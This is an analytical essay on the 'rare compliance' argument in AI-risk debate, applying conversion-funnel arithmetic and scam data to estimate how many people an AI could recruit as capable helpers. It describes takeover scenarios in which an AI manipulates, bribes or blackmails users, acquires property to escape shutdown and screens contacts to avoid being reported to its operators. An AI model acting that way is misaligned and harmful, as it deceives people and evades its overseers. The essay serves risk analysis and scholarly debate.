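# Funnel attrition: how many first replies lead to useful real-world action

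## What is the funnel from a first reply to useful action, and why does it matter for AI risk?

A funnel is a sequence of stages in which only some of the people at each stage reach the next. The share who do is the conversion rate, and the loss of the rest is attrition. Marketers use the word for the path from seeing an advertisement to clicking on it, filling a basket and paying. Charities, political campaigns and recruiters keep similar counts. A conversion rate should always be reported with its denominator, because 5% of the people who clicked on an advertisement is a far smaller group than 5% of the people who saw it.

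The funnel comes up in the debate on AI risk because an AI system has no body, so anyone who fears that one might one day act against human interests has to explain how it would get anything done in the physical world. A common answer, the argument from rare compliance, is that people would do things for it, and that chat services reach so many users that some would help even if nearly all refused. The AI Futures Project, in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), put ChatGPT's traffic at a few hundred million conversations a day. If somebody agreed to a serious request in one conversation in a million, there would be a few hundred agreements a day. The number of separate helpers would be lower, because one heavy user may account for dozens of conversations.

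### Who makes the argument

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave an early version in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's summary of the relevant chapter, lists six "superpowers" that would matter to an AI seeking control of the world. One is social manipulation, which the AI could use to escape human control, win support and steer what people do. The others include hacking and making money. Bostrom defines these powers relative to the other agents around, so his AI is better at manipulation than the people it deals with, and compliance might not be rare.

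In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), Holden Karnofsky imagines a very large number of AI systems, each about as capable as a person working remotely rather than superhuman. He estimates that the computing power used to train the first such system could run several hundred million copies for about a year each. One way they could be dangerous without bodies, he argues, is by recruiting human allies through manipulation, deception, threats or sincere promises of better treatment later. The allies would rent servers and acquire property where the AI systems could run safe from shutdown. Because the property would officially belong to humans, the authorities might not notice anything odd. Karnofsky thinks a fairly modest amount of property could be enough.

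*How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?* is a page in the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They write that an AI could get outside help by "paying, blackmailing, tricking, or even just asking users", much as crime bosses have run their empires from prison. They think a superintelligence might need no more than a couple of assistants with access to a biological laboratory. Yudkowsky's earlier *AGI Ruin* (2022) describes a scenario with only one person, who is bribed or persuaded to do a small piece of laboratory work without knowing that an AI is behind the request.

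None of these passages multiplies a compliance rate by a number of conversations. *Slightly Super Persuasion Will Do*, a post on the forum LessWrong, comes closest. It describes an AI that approaches many people, backs a "portfolio of human proxies" and puts more effort into whichever proxies make progress. The post points out that the leading AI companies can reach almost a billion people through their chat interfaces. As evidence that some adults are easy to sway, it cites users who have damaged their own lives under the influence of a chatbot, though it grants that they are probably more mentally ill than average.

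The argument is clear in outline but gives very little detail about the steps in between. Karnofsky, for example, goes from recruiting an ally to holding property in a few lines. *Set Sail For Fail?*, a sceptical essay on the blog Nintil, complains more broadly that writers on AI risk have published a great deal on what advanced AI might look like and much less on how it would prevail, which they often simply assert. *Analysing a 2036 Takeover Scenario*, a direct reply to Karnofsky, tentatively concludes that his picture leaves out geopolitics and the general messiness of events. Scenarios that need fewer people also tend to require more of each person, as in the one that needs only a couple of assistants but also a laboratory.

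### The objection

People who reply may not act, and those who do will change little if they lack the means. The effect on the world therefore depends on the people who reach the bottom of the funnel. A count of conversations, even in the millions, measures only the top.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are the best-known sceptics to press the first half of this argument. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they question what persuasion experiments measure. Their example is *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*, which tested whether language models could persuade people. Some of its tests required no sacrifice and only asked subjects after the chat whether they believed a claim. Others required a small one, such as giving up a £20 bonus to charity, and people often give to charity anyway. Narayanan and Kapoor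 argue that such results don't necessarily show whether an AI could get anyone to do something dangerous. They also predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own self-interest.

The AI Futures Project replied that it saw no reason to put the ceiling on persuasion at the human level. It argued that every field keeps producing people who surpass the previous best, and that someone who had only seen their native village could hardly have predicted Ronald Reagan. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) later reported four preregistered experiments, with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations, that compared AI systems with human persuaders ranging from laypeople to debate champions. The AI systems were more persuasive, and were nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising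 real-money donations. These results make it hard to hold that skilled humans are already close to the limit of persuasion in general. But Narayanan and Kapoor had already excluded acts like donations from their narrower prediction about self-interest, so that prediction is still open.

Even if the prediction is right, it would limit the rate of compliance, while the argument from rare compliance depends on the number of people contacted. A human con artist also talks a few people into acting against their interests, but he can keep up only so many conversations. An AI system that was merely as persuasive could hold millions. Some requests also wouldn't look like a sacrifice to the person who receives them, since the AI could offer payment, the first item on Yudkowsky and Soares's list. Scepticism about superhuman persuasion therefore leaves most of the question open, and the objection depends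 more on its second half, about means.

A commenter on *Slightly Super Persuasion Will Do* reasons that the people most useful to a power-seeking AI would be security experts and engineers, who are mostly young and male. But the people the commenter has seen become emotionally attached to chatbots are mostly older, and about four-fifths are female. This is one person's impression, not a survey, though it raises the possibility that the people who agree to help an AI are seldom the ones able to do what it needs.

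The post's author also reports a friend's objection that people, unlike software, adapt to a new exploit and push back. If so, conversion rates measured in a scheme's first month will overstate later rates. Someone who drops out late has also seen the request and can report it.

### The stages, with a harmless example

Suppose an AI system contacts many people to get a named building photographed tomorrow, and some of them write back.

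The **first reply** is the first message a contacted person sends back, even if it is only "who is this?" On a chat service, the user usually writes first, so the nearest equivalent is the user's first answer to something the system brought up.

**Sustained engagement** means continuing the exchange long enough to receive a consequential request, one that asks for more than further talk. The photograph is a safe example because it is barely consequential. People drop out at this stage because they get bored, get busy or decide that the stranger is a fraud. Since they leave before being asked to go to the building, we can't tell from their silence whether they would have gone.

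Next comes **compliance**, which is agreeing to the request and starting on it, for example by looking up which bus to take. Some people refuse outright, some ask what the picture is for and dislike the answer, and many agree out of politeness but never start. An experiment that ends by asking people what they now believe doesn't measure compliance.

**Capability** is having the money, skill, access or physical presence that the task requires. A willing person may live 300 kilometres from the building or have a broken phone camera.

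**Carry-through** is finishing the task well enough for it to have its intended effect. A willing, well-placed photographer can still photograph the wrong building, arrive after dark, or forget to send the file until a week later. An outside observer would see this person as a success until almost the end of the task.

A capable helper is someone who complies, has the capability and carries the task through. The order of these stages is partly a convenience, because a person's capability exists before anyone asks. A sender could begin by screening, which means choosing or dropping people by capability or willingness before spending effort on them. For example, the sender could contact only people who live near the building. Within a fixed pool, screening avoids a lot of wasted conversation, but it doesn't increase the number of people who can take the picture.

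### Four kinds of capability

The word "capability" covers four separate things, and a person can have any of them without the others.

- *Money.* Someone agrees to rent a server for a year and cannot pay the first invoice.
- *Skill.* Someone agrees to fix a program written in a language they have never learned.
- *Access.* Someone agrees to photograph the archive room inside the building and has no pass to get in.
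- *Physical presence.* The archivist has a pass and is glad to help, but is abroad all week.

Access is easy to confuse with presence. The archivist still has access while travelling, and a tourist on the pavement outside has none.

How many of an AI system's users could help it depends on the task. Nearly every adult in the right city can photograph a building. In Karnofsky's scenario, the AI's human allies need money, which the AI systems supply as valuable intellectual property and instructions for making more money. In Yudkowsky and Soares's, the human assistants need access to a laboratory, which is harder to provide through a chat, although a system with funds might hire people who already have it.

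The early cases that Yudkowsky and Soares cite asked little of the people involved. One language model caused hundreds of people to turn up for a Halloween parade that did not exist. Others planned an interactive storytelling event and invited humans to it. When OpenAI switched off GPT-4o, which tended to flatter its users, many of them demanded it back. These people acted, which is more than a questionnaire can establish. But attending a parade takes only a free evening, and the crowd came because it wanted to see one. The GPT-4o users were asking for something they liked, and Yudkowsky and Soares themselves say that the model was not trying to gather supporters. *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, The Argument's review of their book, adds that some AI systems have persuaded people to give them large sums of money and that some have organised events, though not well. None of these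 accounts reports how many people saw the request or announcement, so the hundreds at the parade could be a large or a tiny share of those who read about it.

### Why the count starts at the reply

The number of messages sent is a poor starting point for the funnel because the sender can send as many as it likes. Suppose a million messages bring a thousand replies, and ten of those people end up doing the task. That is 1% of replies and 0.001% of messages. If the sender then sends another million messages to dead addresses, the rate per message halves although nobody has behaved differently, while the rate per reply stays at 1%. Spam filters and unread inboxes also lower the rate per message, and an outsider can rarely tell by how much. A reply shows that a person received the message and chose to respond. Losses after that point depend mostly on what people want, what they will agree to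 and what they are able to do.

Starting the funnel at the first reply is also fair to the argument from rare compliance, which assumes that the conversations take place. A popular chatbot can clearly get replies from a great many users.

A funnel that starts at the first reply covers only people who chose to reply to a stranger, and they are probably more curious, more trusting or lonelier than those who delete the message. A rate measured among them does not hold for the general public, so multiplying it by a billion chatbot users would exaggerate the result. The rate has to be multiplied by a number of first replies to an approach similar to the one that produced it.

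### What would settle the question

For any stated task, the two sides disagree about the expected number of capable helpers, which is the number of first replies multiplied by the conversion rate of every later stage. The task must be stated first because it determines what a helper must be able to do and how many helpers are enough. Yudkowsky's laboratory scenario needs one helper. A scheme to hold property in several countries would need more, and they would need money or a way of getting it. If the expected number stays far below what the task needs, even on a generous guess at how many people would reply, the argument from rare compliance fails for that task. A more persuasive AI would rescue the argument only by raising the conversion rates at particular stages. The objection to that argument fails if the expected number is comfortably above what the task needs, even if almost everyone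 who replied dropped out.

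## How do the losses multiply, and when does multiplying mislead?

Written out stage by stage, the calculation of the expected number of capable helpers is:

expected number = first replies × engagement rate × compliance rate × capability rate × carry-through rate

Suppose 10,000 people reply to the stranger who wants a building photographed. If 30% of them stay long enough to hear the request, 10% of those agree and start, half of those live near enough and own a working camera, and 60% of those deliver a usable picture, the expected number of usable pictures is 90. The percentages are illustrative. Halving any of these percentages halves the result, so a steep loss late in the funnel reduces the result by the same proportion as an equally steep loss at the start.

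Each rate is conditional, meaning its denominator is the number of people who passed every earlier stage. The capability rate here counts only people who agreed to take the photograph, and is the share of them who were able to. It may be very different from the share of all adults who own a camera. With the right denominators, the formula always gives the correct final count, because the intermediate counts cancel. It can go wrong when someone fills a gap with a rate from another group of people, which is hard to avoid because a typical study follows its subjects through only one or two stages.

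### The chance of at least one helper

An expected number is an average, so it can be a fraction. If it is 0.2, five such campaigns would produce about one helper between them. When a scenario needs only one helper, the chance of getting at least one is more useful than the expected number. That chance is 1 − e^(−N), where N is the expected number and e is about 2.718. The formula comes from assuming that each of R repliers has the same small chance p of becoming a capable helper. The chance that none of them does is (1 − p)^R, which is very close to e^(−Rp), and Rp is the expected number N. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) also uses e^(−N), for the chance that a galaxy holds no civilisations when the expected number of them is N.

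If the expected number of helpers is 0.1, the chance of getting at least one is 10%. That chance rises to 63% with an expected number of 1, 95% with 3 and more than 99% with 5. If the task needs three people, an expected number of 3 gives only a 58% chance of getting enough.

The formula holds only if the repliers succeed or fail independently. It is still roughly right when some are more likely to help than others, but it can be far off when one event can stop them all. Suppose a scheme would produce ten helpers on average, but there is a 50% chance that a newspaper exposes it in the first week, after which nobody helps. The expected number of helpers is five, so the formula gives a more than 99% chance of at least one, while the real chance is about 50%. A single AI system that talks to everyone has this weakness, because one software update or news report could end all of its conversations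 at once.

### When the same people pass every stage

Suppose 1,000 people reply. Of these, 900 are reluctant and have a 1% chance of passing each of two stages, while 100 are willing and have a 50% chance of passing each.

| Group | Repliers | Expected to pass the first stage | Expected to pass both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reluctant | 900 | 9 | 0.09 |
| Willing | 100 | 50 | 25 |
| All | 1,000 | 59 | about 25 |

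The average rate at the first stage is 5.9%. Someone who knows only that figure and assumes the second stage is equally hard will square it and predict that 3.5 of the original 1,000 people get through both stages. The true figure is 25, about seven times as many. The second stage is equally hard for any given person, but 50 of the 59 people who reach it are willing, so the conversion rate there is about 43%.

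If each person's chance of passing is the same at both stages, the share who pass both is the square of the average chance plus the variance of that chance across people. Squaring the average therefore gives too low a figure unless everyone has the same chance, and the error is largest when a few people are very different from the rest.

Demographers have known about this effect for decades. *Heterogeneity's ruses* (Vaupel and Yashin, 1985) describes how the individuals at highest risk leave a group first, so the pattern for the whole group can look nothing like the pattern for any individual. It warns that if a policy depends on how individuals respond, basing it on the group pattern may be a mistake.

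In *Customer-Base Valuation in a Contractual Setting*, Fader and Hardie (2010) calculate the size of this mistake in dollars for an invented firm. A third of its new customers have a 90% chance of renewing each year, and the rest have a 50% chance. The renewal rate of a group that joined together rises from 63% in its first year to 80% in its fourth, although no customer's chance of renewing has changed. An analyst who applied one pooled renewal rate to all the firm's customers would value them at $4.9 million, 38% below the correct figure of $7.9 million.

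This error makes the argument from rare compliance look weaker than it is, because the argument depends on a few unusual people and an average over everyone hides them. If 5% of subjects comply in a persuasion experiment, everybody might have a 5% chance of complying, or a twentieth of people might nearly always comply. In the second case, far more people would comply again. But the number of unusual people is fixed at 100 in the example, and adding stages can't increase it.

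### Repeated requests

Some tasks need the same person to agree many times. If each helper has a 90% chance of agreeing to each request, 35% of them will agree to ten in a row. At 70%, only 3% will, a twelvefold difference. A person who says yes seven times in ten would seem very cooperative in a single conversation but would rarely complete a task that needs ten requests.

Those figures hold if everyone has the same rate. If half the helpers agree 90% of the time and half agree 70% of the time, 80% will agree to the first request. If every helper agreed 80% of the time, 11% would remain after ten requests. In the mixed group, 19% remain, nearly all of them from the half that agrees 90% of the time.

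The gap is much bigger in real subscription data. In *How to Project Customer Retention*, Fader and Hardie (2007) report on a business where 63.1% of regular customers stayed for at least a year. If the same share had stayed each year, about 0.4% would have remained after twelve years, but 17.3% did. They fitted the first seven years of data with a model in which each customer has a fixed chance of leaving, and that chance differs between customers. Its prediction for year twelve was only 2% too high.

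A good fit doesn't prove that individual customers stayed the same, since people may also renew out of habit. *"How to project customer retention" revisited* (Fader, Hardie and colleagues, 2018) presents a later version of the model that lets each person's chance of leaving rise or fall over time. Among helpers, a rising curve for the group could mean either that early requests sorted out those who were willing all along, or that agreeing once made people more likely to agree again, so the early requests added to the number of willing people.

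Subscriptions are also a favorable case, because the customer faces the same modest decision every year. If someone's requests grew more demanding or more suspicious, the rate might fall from one request to the next, even among the most willing people. The 35% and the 3% also apply only where the same person has to continue. If ten different people can each do one step, the sender has to replace only the person who drops out, and the rest of the work may survive.

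### When the willing are the least able

Multiplying averages can also give a figure that is far too high. Suppose 1,000 people reply to a request that only someone with savings can fulfil, and half of them have savings. Of those with savings, 2% comply, compared with 18% of those without, so the overall compliance rate is 10%. Multiplying 1,000 by 10% and then by 50% gives 50 people who comply and have savings, but there are only ten, because the other 90 who comply have no savings.

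The two overall rates don't determine how many people are both compliant and capable. If 10% of 1,000 repliers comply and 50% are capable, the number of capable compliers could be anywhere from 0 to 100. The exact share who pass both tests is the product of the two rates plus their covariance, which is positive if people who are more likely to comply are also more likely to be capable, and negative if they are less likely to be, as in the case with savings.

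Compliance and carry-through probably go together, since someone keen enough to start a task is more likely to finish it. Whether compliance rises or falls with capability is much less clear, and may differ from task to task. People with money or access to a restricted building often have more to lose, and their employers may have trained them to be suspicious. The forum commenter's guess that the users most attached to chatbots are seldom engineers implies a similar negative covariance. If the guess is right, multiplying the compliance rate from a study of ordinary users by the share of ordinary users who are engineers will overstate the number of willing engineers. More replies would not correct the error, because they would increase the true and estimated numbers in the same proportion.

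### Why scammers send implausible messages

In advance-fee fraud, a stranger emails someone promising a share of a fortune, then asks for money to release it. *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (Herley, 2012) cites an online collection in which 51% of the emails named Nigeria as the source of the money and another 34% named some other West African country. Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, argues that naming Nigeria makes good business sense, even though many readers already associated the country with scams.

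In his model, a target is viable if the scammer can get money out of them. A viable target brings a net gain G, and an attempt on anyone else loses the cost of the attempt, C. Going after everybody is profitable only if the viable share of the population is larger than C/(G + C). If 1% of people are viable, for example, a success has to bring in more than 99 times what a failure costs.

Sending a scam email costs almost nothing, but each first reply begins a correspondence that takes a lot of work. The worst outcome for the scammer is a person who writes back for weeks and then backs out. An absurd opening email drives most such people away before the scammer has put any work into them. Herley accepts that a more plausible email would attract more viable targets, but it would also attract so many people who later back out that profit would fall.

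In an invented example, a plausible email brings 10,000 replies, and 20 of the repliers eventually pay $2,000 each. If every correspondence costs $20 of labour, the scammer spends $200,000 to collect $40,000. An absurd email brings 500 replies and 15 payers, so the scammer spends $10,000 to collect $30,000. The share of repliers who pay is 3% for the absurd email and 0.2% for the plausible one, even though five fewer people pay.

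A discouraging opening lowers the number of replies but raises the rates at later steps. Scam rates measured at those steps are therefore likely to be too high to apply to users of a popular chatbot, who have not been filtered this way. It is also possible to underestimate the total, because an opening so plausible that everyone answers can produce more helpers even if the rate per reply is tiny.

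Herley treats the case where an attempt costs nothing (C = 0) separately, as with spam. It is then worth approaching everyone if there are any viable targets at all. An AI system that could hold conversations very cheaply would be close to this case and would have little reason to put people off. But C also includes the risk of being caught. Herley assumes that online fraudsters run a negligible risk of arrest, whereas an AI system hiding its plans from its operators would take a risk with every person it approached, because any of them could forward the conversation. If one report were enough to get the system shut down, C would be large even with free computing, and a cautious system would approach few people.

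Herley also works out how badly a sender fares when viable people are rare. In one example, a scammer shown one viable and one non-viable person ranks the viable one higher 90% of the time, and gains nine times as much from a success as they lose from a failure. When 10% of people are viable, the scammer profits most by pursuing 82% of those viable people. When 1% are viable, the figure drops to 34%, because the rest are too hard to distinguish from non-viable people. A tenfold fall in viable people thus produces about 24 times fewer victims, and in harsher cases a thousand times fewer. Learning to screen would also be hard, because the scammer needs many examples of viable people to find out what they look like. A search for users who are both willing and have access to a laboratory would face the same difficulty.

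Even a profitable strategy can fail for a long time. Herley considers a scammer who finds one victim in every thousand attempts on average. After a thousand attempts, the expected number of victims is 1, but the chance of having found nobody is e^(−1), or 36.8%. At $20 an attempt, a scammer who has found nobody by then is $20,000 in debt.

This is all a model, and Herley did not test it by sending out two versions of an email and comparing the results. Scammers' frequent use of "Nigeria" fits his explanation, but it would also fit scammers copying one another's templates.

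### The multiple-stage fallacy

Anyone who breaks an event into enough steps can make it look improbable. Yudkowsky named this the multiple-stage fallacy, and *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (jefftk, 2016) quotes his argument at length before responding to it. One of Yudkowsky's examples was the statistician Nate Silver's list of six stages at which Donald Trump's campaign for the Republican nomination might fail. Another was a blog post by jefftk that multiplied probabilities to estimate the chance of cryonics working, with future doctors reviving someone frozen at death.

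Yudkowsky's main complaint is about conditional probabilities. Someone estimating the chance of passing the fifth stage has to assume that the first four have already been passed, and should update their other beliefs to match. He suspects that Silver estimated the later stages using beliefs from before Trump had won anything. Yudkowsky adds that even people who know the rule tend to adjust too little. In the funnel, this is the same error as in the 5.9%. A person who has talked to a stranger for a week, heard an odd request and started on it is no longer an average person, and an estimate of whether they will finish should reflect that. If a researcher measures a rate only among people who got that far, the rate is already conditional.

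He also objects that a list of stages often leaves out alternatives, so not every stage has to happen. In the funnel, someone who lacks money might get it from the sender, and someone who can't reach the building might know a person who can. Each extra route adds its own expected number of helpers to the total, as long as nobody counts the same helper twice. A calculation that follows only the main route therefore gives a minimum.

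His remaining point is that people dislike giving probabilities near 0% or 100%, so a sceptic can lower the answer just by listing more stages. If the true chance that a willing person finishes the photograph is 60%, splitting the work into five steps and giving each a reasonable-sounding 60% lowers the estimate to 8%. This is less of a risk with the four stages after the first reply than with a list of twenty, but it is still tempting to subdivide them.

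Middling guesses make the final estimate too low when the true rates are high, but they can also make it too high when one rate is extremely low, which may well happen in this funnel. Someone who hesitates to write down anything below 5% will put compliance with a dangerous request at 5%. If the true rate is one in a million, that guess is 50,000 times too high, and no plausible underestimate at the other stages would make up for it.

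In reply, jefftk says that every estimate in the cryonics post was conditional on the stages before it, and that there was no other significant route to revival. The post was also written by someone who wanted cryonics to succeed. He concedes that it is very hard to imagine a series of surprises as vividly as one would experience them, and that this is a reason to trust such models less. He still defends the method, using conversion funnels as an example. He says people routinely estimate each step of a funnel and multiply, and that they do "a lot better" than people who guess the overall rate directly.

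He gives no figures for that claim, but it is plausible for online shops, which can count thousands of earlier visitors at every step. Nobody has a comparable record of people whom an AI system asked to do something consequential. The defence applies to stages that researchers have measured on similar people, but Yudkowsky's warnings still apply to any stage whose rate someone had to guess.

### Distributions instead of point estimates

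An honest guess can be uncertain by a factor of a hundred or more. People usually pick one best value for each stage, a point estimate, and multiply. Sandberg and colleagues show how misleading this can be in the debate about extraterrestrial life. The Fermi paradox is the puzzle that we see no sign of other civilisations in a galaxy with so many stars. To estimate how many civilisations there should be, people usually use the Drake equation, which is also a funnel. It starts with the rate at which stars form and multiplies by the share that have planets, the share of suitable planets where life begins, and so on.

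In the simplest example from Sandberg and colleagues, the chance of intelligent life at a star is the product of nine factors, each of which could lie anywhere between 0 and 0.2. Using the point estimate of 0.1 for each gives a chance of one in a billion. With 100 billion stars, the expected number of inhabited ones is then 100, and the chance of an empty galaxy is less than one in 10^43. When they instead drew each factor at random from its range and repeated the calculation many times, the galaxy was empty 21% of the time, because several factors were sometimes low together and made the product tiny. The average was still 100, because other draws gave far more.

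They then used ranges based on current science, which are enormously wide for the origin of life. The average number of civilisations in the galaxy was 27 million, but half the results were below 0.32.

Now suppose a million people reply, and the share who become capable helpers is equally likely to be one in 10,000, one in 100,000, one in a million, one in 10 million or one in 100 million. The expected number of helpers ranges from 100 down to 0.01 across the five cases, and the average is 22. Putting 22 into 1 − e^(−N) implies that the chance of getting no helpers is one in several billion. Calculating the chance for each case and then averaging gives a 55% chance of at least one helper and a 45% chance of none. As in the newspaper example, the formula fails because a low rate would affect all the repliers at once.

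Which figure to use depends on what the helpers are for. If one helper is enough, the 55% is the relevant figure. If each extra helper adds to the harm, the average of 22 matters more, even though four of the five cases fall below it and the most extreme case accounts for nearly all of it. The calculation should include both figures and the range.

Bates, in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, applies the approach to AI catastrophe as a whole. Bates argues that "means are misleading" when conditional probabilities are uncertain by several orders of magnitude, gives a best estimate of 1.6%, and thinks it more likely than not that we live in a world where the risk is below 3%. Even if we probably do, the overall risk could be much higher, because it is an average over all the possible worlds, weighted by their probability, and a minority of dangerous worlds can raise it. Sandberg and colleagues also use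 an average. They average the chance of an empty galaxy over all the possible values, whereas the older method put one average value into the formula.

They also treat the factors as unrelated, and found that two kinds of correlation they tested had only a modest effect. In a funnel the correlations could well be stronger. If nobody knows how persuasive a future AI system will be, its engagement and compliance rates are both uncertain, and they will turn out high or low together. If each rate is equally likely to be 1% or 9%, multiplying the averages gives 0.25%. But if the two always move together, the true average is 0.41%, and the sender's actual rate is either 0.01% or 0.81%, an 81-fold difference.

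## How many people who respond to a scam go on to pay?

Fraud is one of the few activities where strangers ask very large numbers of people for something costly and somebody counts the results. Some of the best recent figures come from leaked internal files of two groups of call centres that sold fake investments. The Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project (OCCRP), a network of journalists, investigated the files with Swedish Television and more than 30 other outlets for *Scam Empire* (2025). One group worked from Georgia, and the other, larger group had offices in Israel, Bulgaria, Ukraine, Spain and Cyprus. Most of their victims saw an online advertisement for a trading platform, left their contact details and received a phone call.

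About 1 in 14 (7%) of the people who registered made a first deposit, usually of $250, according to *The Milking*, an analysis of the leak by Qurium, a digital forensics non-profit. In an article on the marketers who placed the advertisements, Qurium (2025) traces this figure to the larger network's internal "conversion reports".

Registering is close to a first reply, because the person has answered an approach and can now be called. The 7% is therefore the share of registrants who got through all four later stages of the funnel when the task was a modest one, paying $250. Out of 10,000 registrants, about 700 stayed on the phone, agreed, had the money and completed the transfer.

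The other 93% includes people the agents dropped. Agents asked each registrant about age, occupation and salary, and Qurium describes a 21-year-old whose agent quickly gave up on her, presumably because she was unlikely to have much money. Citizens of the United States, Germany, Israel and Russia were excluded. Registrants also had to upload an identity document and a utility bill, which often took several attempts, and some probably gave up at that stage or never answered the phone. The 7% figure doesn't separate these losses from refusals, so it can't be split into an engagement rate and a compliance rate.

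The registrants had seen an advertisement for easy profits and asked to hear more, so they were not typical members of the public. The marketers, known as affiliates, earned a fee only when somebody deposited money, so they had a reason to look for people likely to pay. OCCRP describes the marketing records in the leak as "messy and incomplete", so the 7% should be treated as approximate.

Qurium estimates that at least a tenth of the money taken went to affiliates, at roughly $1,000 for each new depositor. The larger network took more than $247 million. A tenth of that would pay for about 25,000 new depositors, which is close to the nearly 27,000 payers reporters counted. This supports the estimates of the fee and the number of payers, but doesn't confirm the 7%.

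The Georgian files include recordings of more than a million calls with potential victims between May 2022 and February 2025, according to The Irish Times' *I'll have to tell my husband I've lost all our money* (2025). Just over 6,000 people paid in that period, or one for about every 165 calls. One person might receive dozens of calls, many of them after paying, so this isn't a conversion rate. The recordings total only a little over 20,000 hours, or just over a minute per call, so most calls must have ended almost at once.

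### After the first deposit

Agents in the call centres' "conversion" department collected the $250. They worked from a script and were probably junior staff. Once a deposit arrived, they handed the victim to the "retention" department, where a supposed trading expert rang the next day and tried to build a personal relationship. Many victims stayed in touch with the retention agents for six months or more. These agents pressed them to move up to account levels that required €10,000 or more, and when victims tried to withdraw their money, the agents invented taxes, fees or investigations that required another payment. OCCRP's *Trail of Broken Lives Leads to Kyiv Call Center* describes a "retention" desk at an older call centre in Kyiv that preyed on the people worst affected.

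The business depended on these later payments. The larger network paid affiliates about $1,000 for each new victim, who deposited $250, so it lost about $750 per victim before paying any wages. In return, it got a list of people who had shown that they could and would send money to a stranger.

Qurium doesn't report how many depositors paid a second time, but the totals in its *Scam Empire FAQ* give some indication. People who paid the larger network sent an average of about $9,200 each. If they had all stopped at $250, the network would have collected less than $7 million, under 3% of what it took. The Georgian average was a little under $5,900. Investigate Europe's *Scam Europe* describes an alleged call-centre network in Belgrade that made over €250 million from 70,000 victims, or about €3,600 each.

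Payers certainly lost unequal amounts, though it's hard to say how unequal. An average of $9,200 would result if every payer sent roughly that amount, or if nine in ten stopped at $250 and the tenth sent about $90,000. Reporters contacted more than 200 people listed as investors, and 206 told them they had been scammed. Their confirmed losses came to over $20 million, an average of about $97,000. They were fewer than 1% of all payers across the two operations but accounted for about 7% of the money. Financial Mirror reports that a Spanish architect lost €400,000 to the larger network within a month, and Finance Magnates lists losses of £162,000, £100,000 and £50,000. Journalists may well have looked for people with large losses, so these cases can't be used to estimate what other payers lost.

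Given the average, no more than about 9% of the larger network's payers can have sent $100,000 or more, because that many people would already account for all the money. If the 7% applies to the same period, at most one registrant in 150 sent that much. The true share was probably well below this, since the limit assumes that the other payers sent nothing.

Some people stopped because they became suspicious or refused, like a middle-aged Canadian man whom the agents passed from one colleague to another. Others ran out of money. A third department, called recovery, contacted people who already knew about the fraud and offered to get their money back for a fee. Qurium found that this department had little success because the victims were warier by then and had no money left. Someone in the funnel can therefore keep complying until they are no longer able to pay.

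### Pharmacy spam

The classic measurement of an online scam is *Spamalytics* (Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues, 2008). The researchers infiltrated Storm, a network of infected computers that criminals used to send spam. They ran several of the machines that passed orders to the rest, and changed the links in some of the outgoing emails so that anyone who clicked would reach a harmless copy of the advertised site. This let them track how people responded to real spam without sending any extra.

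The researchers followed a pharmacy campaign that sent about 348 million emails over 26 days. Mail servers accepted about 24% of them, and an unknown share of those went straight into spam folders. After removing automated visits, the researchers counted 10,522 visits to their copy of the pharmacy and 28 attempts to buy something, a rate of 0.27%, or 1 in 376. The copy returned an error at checkout, so no purchase was completed, and some of the cards might have been declined on a working site. With so few attempts, chance alone could easily have produced 19 or 40, a rate of 0.18% or 0.38%.

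Twenty-eight people attempted a purchase. That is one for every 12 million emails sent, or one for every 3 million that a mail server accepted. The address list contained many duplicates, and counting each address once gives one attempted purchase for every 7.6 million addresses.

Two other Storm campaigns in the study asked visitors to run a free program. Their emails claimed that a friend had sent an electronic postcard, and the linked site offered the program to open it. The real program infected the visitor's computer, but the researchers had replaced it with a harmless one that only reported back. In one campaign, 316 of 3,827 visitors ran it, and in the other, 225 of 2,721 did. Both rates are 8.3%, about 31 times the purchase rate at the pharmacy.

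The campaigns may have attracted different kinds of visitors, so price may not explain the whole gap. Still, it is rare for the same researchers to count the results of two requests that the same senders made in the same weeks. People were much more willing to do something that was free and seemed harmless. They also didn't know what they were agreeing to, and the senders needed nothing more from them once the program had run.

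Kanich and colleagues strongly caution against assuming their rates hold in any other context, and both spam and the defences against it have changed since 2008. The study still shows how a tiny rate can add up. The researchers estimated they had intercepted about 1.5% of the Storm network. If the rest performed equally well, the whole pharmacy campaign attracted nearly 1,900 would-be buyers in 26 days and brought in about $7,000 a day.

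### Cryptocurrency giveaways

In a giveaway scam, a website that appears to belong to a celebrity or company promises to send back double any cryptocurrency people pay in. *Give and Take* (Liu, Kappos and colleagues, 2024) studied 457,248 tweets that promoted such sites, mostly from the first half of 2022, and 2,069 YouTube livestreams from July 2023 to January 2024. Cryptocurrency transactions are public, so the researchers could look up payments to the addresses on each site. They counted payments made within a week of a tweet, or between the start of a livestream and eight hours after it ended.

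By this method, 528 senders paid after tweets and 399 after livestreams, or about one victim per 1,000 tweets and four per 100,000 livestream views. The time limits excluded 57% of the payments to the tweeted addresses and about two-thirds of those to the livestreamed addresses. Some of the excluded payments probably came from victims who had found the sites another way. Counting every payment would raise the total takings from $4.6 million to $11.3 million.

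These data give more information about repeat payments than the call-centre leak does. The 528 senders who followed tweets made 671 payments, so at most 143 of them (27%) can have paid more than once. For livestreams, 399 senders made 638 payments, so the limit is 60%. Even these limits may be too high. More than half of the payments came through cryptocurrency exchanges, which can send money for many customers from one address, so some apparent repeat payers may have been different people.

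Half of the money from the tweets came from 24 payments, which averaged about $56,000. The smallest 507 payments averaged about $530 and made up a tenth of the total. For livestreams, 20 payments supplied half of the money. Two schemes with the same number of payers could therefore raise very different sums, depending on whether they reached a few rich people.

### Why these rates cannot be chained

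Such figures cannot be multiplied together to make one long funnel. The livestream rate of four in 100,000 views, for instance, already counts only people who paid. Multiplying it by the 7% from the call centres would filter for payment a second time and make the answer 14 times too small.

In the pharmacy campaign, 0.003% of emails led to a visit and 0.27% of those visits led to an attempted purchase. Because both rates come from the same emails, multiplying them gives the rate of attempted purchases per email. A similar calculation using the call centres' 7% would require knowing what share of the people who saw the advertisements registered.

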